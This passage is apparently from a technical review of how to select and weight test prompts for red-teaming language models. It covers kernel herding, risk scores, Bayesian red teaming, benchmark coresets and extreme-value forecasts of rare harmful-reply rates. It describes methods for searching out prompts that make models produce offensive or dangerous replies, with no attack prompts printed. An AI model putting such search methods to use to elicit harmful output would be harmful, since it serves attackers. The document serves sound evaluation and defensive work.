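In the *Uncertainty Herding* comparison, classifiers trained on images chosen by greedy k-centre were 1.4 to 13 percentage points less accurate than those trained on random images, across every dataset and budget. However, Bae and colleagues found that k-centre generally beat random choice when they made some classes much rarer than others. Its preference for isolated points seems to help when many of those points belong to small but real groups.

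Removing garbled text before selection would help, but some working attacks contain apparent nonsense, so a filter could delete them too. It is safer to cap the number of isolated prompts selected and to inspect a few of them before testing the rest.

### Herding towards a different target

A team can also keep herding but change the target. Shao and colleagues do this with their factor $\alpha$, which scales down each prompt's mean similarity to the pool. In the three-cluster pool, this is equivalent to using a target in which a fraction $\alpha$ follows the pool and the rest is split evenly between clusters. At $\alpha = 0.9$, C's target share rises from 0.1% to 3.4%, and herding picks it 11th instead of 401st. With thousands of clusters, the effect would be much weaker because each cluster's even share would be tiny.

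A more selective option is to give each prompt a risk score $r(x) > 0$ and herd towards

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\, r(x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\, r(x')}.$$

If C's score is 100 and every other prompt's is 1, the clusters have weights of 799, 200 and 100. Their target shares become 72.7%, 18.2% and 9.1%. The first six picks are A, A, B, A, A and C.

The raw failure rate in this set is 1 in 6, far above the true 0.1%. To recover the original average, the team weights each result by $1/r(x)$:

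$$\mathbb{E}_p[f] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[f/r]}{\mathbb{E}_q[1/r]} \approx \frac{\sum_t f(x_t)/r(x_t)}{\sum_t 1/r(x_t)}.$$

After six picks the estimate is $0.01/5.01$, or 0.2%. After eleven picks the set has eight A prompts, two B prompts and C. The estimate is then 0.1%, which is correct, so the same set of tests both finds the failure and measures the average.

The method works this well because the score was right. Suppose the scorer instead rates the familiar requests in A ten times as risky as everything else, including C. C's target share then falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 8,191, and herding doesn't pick it in the first 800 steps. A score that misses a kind of failure makes that failure harder to find than using no score would. If the team does test such a prompt, its low score also gives it a large weight in the average, so one failure can change the estimate substantially.

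In 2023, Lee and colleagues tested a simple risk score that ranked prompts by how offensive the prompts themselves were. In one pool of machine-written dialogue, the 20,000 most offensive prompts drew offensive replies from a chatbot 41.5% of the time, compared with 4.2% for random prompts. But when GPT-3 continued a piece of text, the most offensive openings led to toxic continuations 24.0% of the time, compared with 34.1% for random openings.

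A score can instead come from data about failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) trained a predictor of an agent's failure probability, partly on data gathered while the agent was learning. In its two experiments, searching with the predictor found failures with 198 and 3,100 times fewer samples. A comparable predictor for a language model could be trained on failures of earlier versions, but it would have little information about failures that first appear in the new version.

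A team unsure which target to use can choose one set of prompts and weight it differently for each target. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* describes a method that selects a shared set of examples and weights them separately for each dataset. The team could then use the same graded replies to produce estimates for logged use, the full pool and a risk-weighted target. Reweighting can't make up for a region with no selected prompts.

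The paper also describes an older algorithm, MMD-critic, that adds "criticisms", which are points the selection represents poorly. They have the largest values of

$$w(x) = a(x) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} k(x, x_t),$$

where $a(x)$ is again the mean similarity to the pool. After the first five herding picks from the example pool, this is −0.001 for A, 0 for B and 0.001 for C, so C is the top criticism. One pick earlier, A scores 0.049 and comes first. Criticisms therefore find rare prompts only when the selection already matches the large groups very closely, which is unlikely in a varied pool.

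### Weighting coverage by the model's uncertainty

None of these rules needs the tested model's replies, unless they go into a risk score. Weighted coverage is a simple way to include information from a model:

$$F_w(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(y_i) \max_{x \in S} k(y_i, x).$$

*Uncertainty Herding* sets $w$ to the uncertainty of the classifier being trained and updates it after each round of labels. It also shrinks the kernel's bandwidth as labels accumulate, so the rule gradually moves from covering the pool to picking individual uncertain images. The rule beat random choice in all 13 combinations of dataset and budget, by 0.8 to 11.2 percentage points. A red team would need a separate failure predictor, trained on the replies graded so far, because a language model's next-word uncertainty differs from uncertainty about whether its reply will be harmful.

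Nian, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization*, applied weighted coverage to language models. They were choosing questions on which to compare candidate instructions for a model. Their weights are

$$w(y) = (1-\lambda) + \lambda\,(1 - c(y)),$$

where $c(y)$ is the model's confidence in the correct answer, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They set $\lambda = 0.5$, so the hardest question counts at most twice as much as the easiest. In the pool where A has 17 topics, even this maximum advantage for C wouldn't be enough. Another A topic would add 2.35 and C would add 1, so C would still come 19th.

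With small question sets, instructions chosen this way averaged 67.8% on three reasoning and science benchmarks, while those chosen using random questions averaged 65.7%. With larger sets, the averages were 66.4% and 66.3%. Each figure averages only two runs, so the gain with small sets is at most suggestive. The questions were also selected to find a better instruction, and a question can help compare instructions without exposing a rare failure.

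### Bayesian optimisation for red-teaming

Lee and colleagues had already used the model's replies more directly. Their method, Bayesian red teaming, looks for the next prompt that maximises

$$L(x) = R(x) - \lambda\, B(x).$$

Here $R(x)$ is a classifier's score for the offensiveness of the reply, and $B(x)$ measures word overlap between $x$ and the failing prompts found so far. The overlap is easy to compute in advance, but $R$ is unknown until the model replies. The method estimates it with a Gaussian process on prompt embeddings, which gives each untested prompt an expected score and an uncertainty. It then chooses prompts by expected improvement,

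$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(L(x) - L^{+},\, 0)\big],$$

where $L^{+}$ is roughly the best value so far. A prompt can rank highly because it resembles known failures or because its outcome is very uncertain. The method starts with random prompts and then works in batches, using a determinantal point process to keep each batch varied.

In the three-cluster pool, one pass in A and one in B would let the Gaussian process predict the results for the other 997 prompts in those clusters. C would be the only uncertain prompt left, so it would be tested next. If C had 39 neighbours, the first failure there would also raise their expected scores. Coverage rules chosen in advance can't use a failure to guide later choices in this way.

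With 20,000 queries to a chatbot, Bayesian red teaming found between two and thirteen times as many failures as random choice in five pools. The largest improvement raised the failure rate from 0.8% to 10.3% of queries, and the failing prompts were slightly more varied than those found by random choice. The gains were smaller when the team could already score the prompts for offensiveness. In one pool, Bayesian red teaming with those scores had a failure rate of 52.5%, compared with 41.5% for choosing the highest-scoring prompts. In three other pools, the two rates differed by less than one percentage point.

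The chatbots tested are now very old. The classifier's mistakes also affect which prompts the method chooses. If the classifier wrongly marks a harmless reply as offensive, the Gaussian process selects more prompts like the one that produced it. Lee and colleagues found far more failures when they also replaced words in the pool's prompts. Reinforcement-learning attackers write new prompts from scratch.

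### Using results from other models

More recently, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, used one Gaussian process for both averages and failures. It doesn't start from nothing, because they train it on other models' past results. To estimate an average, it picks the input that most reduces the uncertainty of the estimate, as in Bayesian quadrature. To find failures, it maximises

$$\mathbf{1}\big[\mu_t(x) + \beta\sigma_t(x) \ge \tau\big] \times \sigma_t^2(x),$$

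where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the predicted failure score and its standard deviation, and $\tau$ is the threshold for a failure. The first factor keeps only inputs that might plausibly fail, and the second prefers the most uncertain of them.

Huang and colleagues tested this method on Gemini 2.5 Flash with 100 queries per run, counting wrong answers as failures. It found failures on 48.0% of questions in an implicit reasoning set, compared with 17.3% for random choice. On school mathematics, the figures were 30.0% and 7.0%. The failures were slightly less diverse, with overall diversity scores of 0.54 and 0.55 on the two sets, compared with 0.59 for random choice on both. These were ordinary, fairly common mistakes, so the results don't show how well the method would find a harmful reply that occurs once in 1,000 prompts.

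The choice of kernel greatly affected the averages. Huang and colleagues built one kernel from past scores, treating two questions as similar if other models tend to get both right or both wrong. With 1% of each dataset labelled, this kernel gave a smaller error than random sampling on all nine datasets. A kernel on unmodified text embeddings did worse than random sampling on seven of the nine, although it beat random sampling on six when they changed the starting assumptions about the failure rate. For red-teaming, this suggests that other models' failures may be a better measure of how similar two prompts are than their subject matter.

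Selecting prompts by past scores can miss failures that are new to the latest model. If every earlier model passed prompt C, the score-based kernel gives it zero variance, so the Gaussian process treats its outcome as known and the method never tests it. Random picks from the full pool remain a useful safeguard, since their chance of finding such a failure doesn't depend on what earlier models did.

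## Do prompts chosen for coverage reproduce a model's full benchmark scores?

In the largest of three 2026 studies, choosing two to six prompts per benchmark by facility location on text embeddings estimated models' scores better than choosing them at random. The other two studies took larger samples from one benchmark at a time, and rules that used only the text of the questions were generally no better than random choice, and often worse. None of the three tested kernel herding, and their results depend heavily on how each study measured similarity.

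### What "close" means for text

The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,u') = \frac{\langle u,u'\rangle}{\|u\|\,\|u'\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, whatever their lengths. As a kernel, it has the same weakness as the plain inner product, because the MMD then compares only average vectors.

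The von Mises-Fisher kernel, named after a probability distribution on the sphere, avoids this by taking an exponential:

$$k(u,u') = \exp\big(\kappa \cos(u,u')\big).$$

The concentration $\kappa$ sets how quickly similarity falls as the angle grows. A prompt with a cosine of 0.9 counts 1.5 times as much as one with a cosine of 0.5 when $\kappa = 1$, and about 3,000 times as much when $\kappa = 20$.

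For embeddings scaled to length 1, the squared distance between $u$ and $u'$ is $2 - 2\cos(u,u')$, so a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth $\sigma$ equals $e^{-\kappa}$ times the von Mises-Fisher kernel with $\kappa = 1/\sigma^2$. The constant factor scales every herding score equally, so both kernels choose the same prompts at a given width, and the choice of width matters more than the choice between them.

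Suppose the target has two examples at right angles to each other, a request for a phishing email and a question about poisons. One candidate is a copy of the phishing request. Another is a vague request for help with a crime, halfway between the two examples, with a cosine of 0.71 to each. At $\kappa = 1$, the average similarity to the target is 1.86 for the copy and 2.03 for the vague request. At $\kappa = 5$, it is 74.7 for the copy and 34.3 for the vague request. The copy has the higher average when $\kappa$ is above about 1.9.

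Wen and Mou call these two tendencies mode-averaging and mode-seeking. With a small $\kappa$, picks crowd around the average of the target and may resemble none of its examples, while a large $\kappa$ makes them crowd around single examples. Herding limits this crowding by lowering a prompt's score for similarity to earlier picks. At $\kappa = 5$, once the set contains the phishing request, another copy of it scores 0.5, the vague request 17.2 and the poisons question 74.2.

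### Evidence from training data

ICLHerd, Wen and Mou's method for herding training examples towards a development set, has three settings to tune: the strength of the deduction for similarity, the mix of two kinds of embedding, and $\kappa$. One kind of embedding comes from the model's hidden states and the other from its gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model. Because the strength of the deduction is adjustable, the method no longer minimises the MMD exactly.

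For each of five tasks, Wen and Mou used ICLHerd to select 10,000 examples and fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on them. The average test score was 36.2, compared with 26.5 for random examples. The next-best method, which takes the nearest candidate to each development example in turn, reached 32.8. Wen and Mou also trained two larger models on the same selections. Across the three models, ICLHerd scored higher than the next-best method in 13 of 15 comparisons, although on the largest model the averages were close, at 40.9 and 40.2.

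Separate experiments tested the kernel width on two tasks, school mathematics and question answering in seven languages. The widths were multiples of a common default based on the median distance between points. These experiments left out the deduction for similarity to earlier picks, so they tested only half of the herding rule.

| Selection rule | School mathematics | Multilingual questions |
|---|---|---|
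| Random choice | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Similarity to the average | 54.3 | 60.3 |
| $\kappa$ at 0.01 times the default | 56.6 | 60.8 |
| $\kappa$ at the default | 56.3 | 60.0 |
| $\kappa$ at 3 times the default | 57.5 | 59.7 |
| $\kappa$ at 10 times the default | 58.8 | 43.1 |
| $\kappa$ at 100 times the default | 55.9 | 45.3 |
| Similarity to the nearest example | 54.7 | 47.2 |

The width that worked best for mathematics gave the worst results on multilingual questions, below even random choice. Wen and Mou found that choosing by the nearest example favoured purely English text on this task, so the selection left out most of the languages it was meant to cover.

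Scores also varied with the kernel and embedding. With the full method, the average over these two tasks was 52.6 for the plain cosine kernel, 59.5 for the Gaussian and 59.9 for the von Mises-Fisher. The small gap between the last two may come from scaling or tuning. Hidden-state embeddings gave 61.6 on mathematics and 51.1 on multilingual questions, while gradient embeddings gave 52.8 and 60.2.

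These scores show that a poor choice of kernel width can remove all the benefit of selection. They measure how much a model learns from the examples, so they don't show which kernel would produce a good test set.

Wen and Mou could also tune the width against a measure of success. They placed selected examples in the model's context and checked how well it predicted the development set. This was 7 to 16 times faster than training and testing a model for each setting. A red team with a new prompt pool has no such measure, but if it has an earlier model's graded replies to the same pool, it could try several widths and keep the one whose selected set best reproduces that model's failure rate.

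The mathematics score was 59.0 with only 10 development examples as the target, compared with 59.1 with all 7,473. This may help a team that herds towards a short list of known attacks. A few examples are apparently enough for an average similarity, at least when they are a random sample of the target and the settings have already been tuned on the full set. But a list of known attacks is rarely a random sample of the attacks a team wants to prepare for.

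### A test on 35 benchmarks

*Coresets Before Score Sets* is the largest of the three studies of test prompts. Its pool has 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks in five categories: tool use, coding, instruction following, knowledge and mathematics. The aim was to choose 70 to 200 prompts that predict the scores of 18 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main measure is the relative error by category,

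$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{c} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \frac{|\hat{s}_{m,c} - s_{m,c}|}{s_{m,c}},$$

where $s_{m,c}$ is model $m$'s true score in category $c$, $\hat{s}_{m,c}$ is the estimate from the selected prompts, and $M$ is the number of models. For a model that truly scores 60% on coding, an error of 0.141 is about 8.5 percentage points.

| Selection rule | 80 prompts | 120 | 160 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
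| Facility location | 0.141 | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.113 |
| Random choice | 0.213 | 0.179 | 0.175 | 0.174 |
| k-means, prompt nearest each cluster centre | 0.254 | 0.217 | 0.180 | 0.141 |
| Determinantal point process, centred embeddings | 0.266 | 0.175 | 0.151 | 0.159 |
| Greedy k-centre | 0.290 | 0.241 | 0.183 | 0.150 |
| Hardest prompts | 0.692 | 0.683 | 0.681 | 0.684 |

With 80 prompts, every rule on text embeddings except facility location did worse than random choice. The standard errors were 0.030 for facility location and 0.022 for random choice, so the gap at this budget is only about twice its uncertainty, but facility location also beat random choice at almost every other budget. The last row is relevant to teams that select the riskiest prompts, because choosing the hardest questions gives a very poor estimate of the average unless the team reweights the results.

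The error in a model's overall score was smaller, at 0.050 for facility location, 0.084 for random choice and 0.139 for k-centre with 80 prompts. An overestimate for coding can cancel an underestimate for mathematics. A red team could likewise get the overall failure rate right while being wrong about every risk category.

Neither the main results nor the appendices include kernel herding, and it's hard to infer how it would have done. The true scores give every benchmark in a category equal weight, but the benchmarks differ in size. MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which consist of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, make up 42% of the pool, while three mathematics contests have 30 questions each. Herding towards the pool would take about 42% of its picks from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which suits estimating the pool's average but not the true scores. Herding towards a target that weights benchmarks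 equally would be a fairer test.

Random choice has the same problem. Given the published benchmark sizes, a uniform draw of 80 prompts would miss 16 or 17 of the 35 benchmarks on average, and a draw of 200 would miss about 10. The estimate leaves out any benchmark with no selected prompts, so it averages different tasks from those it is meant to represent. A random sample with a fixed quota per benchmark would avoid this, but the comparison doesn't include one. Facility location had an advantage because the study set the similarity between prompts from different benchmarks to zero, which discourages the rule from concentrating on one benchmark. Even without that restriction, facility location beat random choice.

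The method embedded each prompt together with its reference answer, software tests or correct code patch where the benchmark supplied them. The study also used the scores of 12 models to tune how many similarities to keep for each prompt, then tested the selection on the other six. Most red-teaming prompts have no reference answer. A team could embed the prompt alone or add its risk category and grading instructions, but these results don't show how well either would work.

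This similarity measure also replaces negative cosines with zero, because facility location needs non-negative similarities. This can be a problem when reusing the measure for herding, because the change can break the positive semi-definiteness that the MMD requires.

### Larger samples from a single benchmark

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CoT-Core*, took 1% to 20% of the questions in each of four benchmarks: MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K (school mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They measured how far the estimated scores of 100 held-out models were from their true scores. The table gives the average error on MMLU in percentage points. The last column shows in how many of the 19 combinations of benchmark and budget each rule had a smaller error than random choice.

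| Selection rule | 1% of MMLU | 10% | 20% | Better than random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | |
| k-means on question text | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 10 of 19 |
| k-centre on question text | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 4 of 19 |
| k-means on question and reasoning | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 15 of 19 |
| k-means on 25 earlier models' results | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 6 of 19 |
| Item response theory, 25 earlier models | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13 of 19 |

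Using question text alone, k-means beat random choice about half the time and k-centre rarely did. Pan and colleagues propose having a language model write out its reasoning for each question, then embedding the question and reasoning together. This method did better, but many of its gains were small fractions of a percentage point.

Their examples suggest why question text can mislead. Two physics questions about particle detectors needed the same calculation from special relativity but were worded differently, and their cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) was 0.55. Two questions about the same spotted star needed different physical laws but were only 0.20 apart. Including generated reasoning changed the distances to 0.21 for the detector pair and 0.39 for the star pair. The reasoning didn't have to be correct, and at the smallest budget, reasoning from a model with about one billion parameters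 worked roughly as well as reasoning from one with 72 billion. A red team could try something similar by embedding each prompt together with a small model's reply, which requires extra computation but no grading.

*LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* tested another coverage rule. It links any two prompts whose embeddings are closer than a chosen threshold, then looks for the largest set with no linked pair. The study used the scores of 66 models on GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval (instruction following) and Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics). At the recommended settings, it compared each selected set with 1,000 random sets of the same size:

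| Benchmark | Prompts kept | Error, selected set | Error, random set | Rank correlation, selected | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 116 of 446 | 4.8 points | 3.0 points | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| IFEval | 200 of 541 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| MMLU-Pro | 284 of 1,000 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 0.985 | 0.992 |
| Omni-MATH | 332 of 1,000 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the subset puts the models in the same order as the full benchmark. The selected sets ranked the models almost as well as random sets did, but their score errors were 1.6 to 3 times as large as those of the random sets. On Omni-MATH, the order was nearly perfect even though the scores were off by almost 5 points on average. A selection that makes every model look better by a similar amount preserves their order but understates their failure rates.

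Of the 2,558 combinations of benchmark, embedding, distance, threshold and solver, only 15.1% produced a set that ranked the models at least as well as the median random set. The rule removes questions from crowded regions, which changes the mix of subjects. On MMLU-Pro, the share of biology questions rose from 5.9% to 12.3%, while the share of mathematics questions fell from 12.5% to 5.6%. At the recommended settings, the selected sets were more evenly balanced across subjects than at least 92% of random sets, even though the rule doesn't use subject labels. This balance helps a team that wants to see every topic, but it makes the unweighted average a less accurate estimate of the full benchmark score.

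The closest available evidence on herding is the paper's comparison with other selection rules at the same sizes. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the error was 4.0 points for independent sets and 3.3 for k-centre, both of which favour sparse regions. It was 2.1 points for both k-means and k-medoids, a similar rule that takes the most central prompt in each cluster, and 1.9 for random choice. Like herding, k-means and k-medoids follow the density of the pool more closely, which suggests that herding would avoid most of the distortion but estimate the average little or no better than random choice. This is a guess, since herding chooses points differently.

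### Why the results differ

The budget explains part of the difference. On MMLU, the error of a random sample fell from 3.3 points with about 140 questions to 0.6 points with about 2,800. A selected set can also have an error because its mix of questions differs from the benchmark's, and this error need not shrink as the set grows. When questions were selected by k-means on their text, the error was still 2.5 points with 2,800 questions. Within a single benchmark, a large budget therefore favours random choice.

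But budget can't explain everything, because in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, k-means and k-centre went from worse than random to better as the budget grew. The mix of tasks probably matters more there. The paper uses 35 very different benchmarks and gives each one in a category equal weight, so a selection rule gains a lot by including all of them, and these two rules may have needed more prompts to do so. There is less to gain within a single benchmark. In the independent-set comparison, random samples with the right share of each subject had almost the same errors as simple random samples: 3.0 points for both on GPQA, 1.7 for both on MMLU-Pro, and 1.5 against 1.6 on Omni-MATH.

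A pool of 100,000 red-teaming prompts could resemble either case. If the team reports a separate failure rate for each of 30 risk categories, some of them tiny, it needs prompts from all 30. Drawing a set number of random prompts from each category would achieve this more simply than using an embedding. If the team reports one failure rate for the whole pool, 500 random prompts already give a small standard error, so a better selection rule could reduce it only a little.

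The studies also used different amounts of information about earlier models. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, predicts the chance of a correct answer from estimates of the question's difficulty and the model's ability. Using results from 25 earlier models, Pan and colleagues found that the method beat random choice at all five budgets on MMLU but did worse than random choice at all five on MMLU-Pro.

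Item response theory did better with more models. The independent-set study fitted it to about 60 models at a time and tested it on the rest. It estimated scores to within 3 points on average, using 30 prompts from IFEval, 50 from Omni-MATH and 75 each from GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Random sets of broadly similar sizes had errors of around 4 points. Another approach, anchor points, chooses questions that represent groups with similar results across models. Using results from 33 models, it ranked held-out models slightly worse than random choice did, except with very small sets.

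With few models, past results can be too noisy to show which questions are similar. *Coresets Before Score Sets* learned an embedding of each question from model results, then did so again with a different group of 12 models. The correlation between the two sets of similarities ranged from 0.30 to 0.92, depending on the benchmark. With 80 prompts, facility location had an overall error of 0.141 on the embeddings learned from results, compared with 0.050 on text embeddings. Text embeddings don't depend on the group of models, so they are a sensible default for a new pool.

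The same study chose whole subjects from MMLU, using the correlations between subjects across 5,451 models, and predicted a new model's scores on the remaining subjects. Five of the 57 subjects explained 91.8% of the variation when chosen by facility location and 89.3% when chosen at random. With 20 subjects, the figures were 96.5% and 92.4%. Red teams rarely have nearly this much data, because few developers publish graded replies for each harmful prompt.

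### Do neighbouring prompts have the same outcome?

Selection by embedding assumes that a tested prompt is informative about its untested neighbours. To test this, *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* paired every discarded prompt with the nearest selected prompt and counted how many of the 66 models got both right or both wrong. It then replaced the neighbour with a random prompt of the same subject and difficulty, and counted again.

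| Benchmark | Same outcome, nearest neighbour | Same outcome, matched random prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The neighbour was barely more informative than the matched prompt, with a difference of at most 1.3 percentage points for all six embedding models. Agreement of 58% is low. If 70% of models answer each of two questions correctly, the results would agree that often even if they were independent.

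Neighbours in the embedding space were usually from the same subject, and their difficulties were weakly correlated, at 0.10 to 0.21 compared with zero for random pairs. On Omni-MATH, the correlation was 0.44 for the benchmark's own difficulty ratings. Once the study had matched subject and difficulty, though, closeness in the embedding space added almost nothing. A team that already has good topic labels may therefore gain little from comparing embeddings more finely, apart from removing near-duplicates.

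Refusals may behave differently from answers to exam questions. A model trained to refuse requests about poisons might refuse nearly all of them, so the topic alone would predict most outcomes. It might also fail on a particular disguise used across many topics, and a topic-based embedding would place those failures far apart. Since both patterns can occur, a team should repeat the neighbour test on graded replies from its own earlier models before relying on herding.

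When failures are rare, checking whether neighbouring prompts have the same outcome is a poor test. If 2% of prompts fail, two unrelated prompts have the same outcome 96% of the time, simply because both usually pass. A better measure is how often the nearest neighbour of a failing prompt also fails. A rate close to 2% would mean the embedding doesn't help locate failures, while a rate of 40% would mean failures form clusters that herding or a coverage rule could use. Comparing that rate with the rate for other prompts in the same risk category would then show whether the embedding adds information beyond the category label.

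### Average scores and rare failures

Failures are common on these benchmarks. Even the best of the 66 models got about 10% of MMLU-Pro questions and 20% of GPQA questions wrong. Most of the score errors in the tables above are between 0.6 and 5 points, so a subset could omit every prompt in a cluster that makes up 0.1% of the benchmark and still reproduce the full scores very well.

Two rankings can also be highly correlated but have different models at the top. On GPQA, the ranking from the recommended independent set had a correlation of 0.975 with the full ranking, but the two shared only three of their top five models. A team that used a similar subset to pick the safest of several candidate models could easily pick the wrong one.

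None of these studies tested whether a selected subset keeps rare safety failures. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* warns that aggressive pruning may drop rare but important capabilities, and that this matters most in safety-critical evaluation. To test whether rare failures are kept, a study would need a large, fully graded pool of prompts that includes some known rare failures, and a count of how many of those each selection rule kept.

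## How can rare failure rates be estimated from a small test?

When a failure is too rare to appear in a small test, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its rate but no estimate. Researchers have two main ways to estimate the rate. They can extrapolate from prompts that came close to failing, or sample replies from a distribution in which failures are common and correct for the change. The right choice depends partly on whether a few prompts cause the failure or many prompts cause it occasionally.

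### Rare prompts and rare replies

The elicitation probability $e(x)$ of a prompt $x$ is the chance that one sampled reply to it is a failure. The failure rate under a distribution $p$ is the average of these probabilities, $\sum_x p(x)\,e(x)$.

Suppose model A always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest, while model B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each time it replies to any prompt. Both have a failure rate of 0.01%, and a test with one reply to each of 500 random prompts has about a 5% chance of catching a failure from either model. With 20 replies to each prompt, the chance of catching B rises to 63%, but the chance of catching A stays at 5%. Catching A takes more prompts, or better-chosen ones. Herding and the other selection rules can't help with B, because every prompt is equally likely to expose it.

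Real models have some of both problems. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. For each request, it compared 10,000 randomly sampled replies from each model with the single reply that the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
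|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated grader labelled the replies, and its mistakes matter more as failures get rarer. If a grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless replies, 63% of requests would appear to fail at least once in 10,000 replies even if the model never failed. The low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that this grader wrongly flags fewer than that, at least among their refusals. But no method in this section can measure a failure rate much below its grader's rate of false alarms.

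### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst prompt will be in a deployment much larger than the test. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw $m$ prompts at random from the distribution expected in deployment, and measure $e(x)$ for each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $s(x) = -\log(-\log e(x))$, which rises as $e(x)$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them against the logarithm of their frequency. The $r$-th highest of $m$ scores has frequency $r/m$, so with 1,000 prompts the highest stands for 1 in 1,000 and the tenth for 1 in 100.
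4. Extend the line to a rarer frequency and convert the score back to a probability.

For example, suppose the 1-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the 1-in-1,000 prompt has one of 0.01. A line through these two points gives:

| Frequency of prompts at least this bad | $-\log e$ | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 (measured) |
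| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | −1.12 | 0.05 (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | −0.72 | 0.13 (forecast) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.36 | −0.31 | 0.26 (forecast) |

Each row adds 0.41 to the score, which multiplies $-\log e$ by two thirds. The worst prompt in the test fails once in 100 attempts, but the worst of 100,000 should fail about once in eight. The double logarithm keeps every forecast below 1, whereas a straight line through $\log e$ itself would forecast a probability of 1 for the worst prompt in 100,000 and 10, which is impossible, for the worst in a million.

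The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the number of values above a high threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises, so every tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the highest score by about the same amount. Some distributions have tails of a different shape, and Jones and colleagues chose the exponential tail partly by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models. When they measured elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling, many but not all of the tails were roughly straight.

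In the example, the same line reaches an elicitation probability of 0.5 at about one prompt in 47 million, so prompts that fail more often than not should be about that rare. The team can also use the line to estimate the chance of at least one failure in $n$ queries, which is $1 - \prod_i (1 - e(x_i))$. This chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to cause a failure. With 10,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of 0.0001, it is 63%.

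### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts, which they split into small test sets and much larger simulated deployments. In most experiments, $e(x)$ was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling or grading any replies.

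Of the forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, deployment sizes and models, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. For the average to be that high, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even a large ratio often meant a small absolute error.

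The baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to assuming that $-\log e$ is log-normal. Its forecasts therefore depended mostly on typical prompts. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the worst prompt 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the fit to the top ten. The gap was much wider for forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a high elicitation probability. The error was 0.8 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 6) for the top-ten fit and 3.7 (a factor of about 4,500) for the baseline. This is good evidence that safety teams can learn little about the worst prompts from typical ones.

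In a smaller experiment closer to ordinary red-teaming, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, and counted a reply as a failure if it contained a keyword specific to the substance. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases.

They also used forecasts to decide whether a cheap or an expensive model should write the attack prompts. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

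The forecast depends on only ten points, and the highest affect it most. In the two-point example, raising the top value from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the forecast for 1 in 100,000 from 0.13 to 0.29. The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, so the example's figure of one prompt in 47 million is a longer extrapolation than any the experiments tested.

The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. If the test prompts are drawn from logs of past use, this may be roughly true for ordinary users, but it is false for attackers who adapt to the model's replies.

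### Why the method needs random prompts

The third step uses a prompt's rank to estimate its frequency. The highest of 1,000 scores represents a 1-in-1,000 event only if the prompts are a random sample. Because herding favours typical wordings, the tail of a herded set may not resemble the tail of the pool.

Suppose a herded set of 1,000 prompts leaves out the most unusual wordings. Its tenth-highest elicitation probability is still 0.001, but its highest is 0.003 instead of 0.01. The forecast for 1 in 100,000 then falls from 0.13 to 0.016, an eightfold underestimate caused by a few missing prompts. In a real test, the error could be in either direction, and the herded set alone would not show which.

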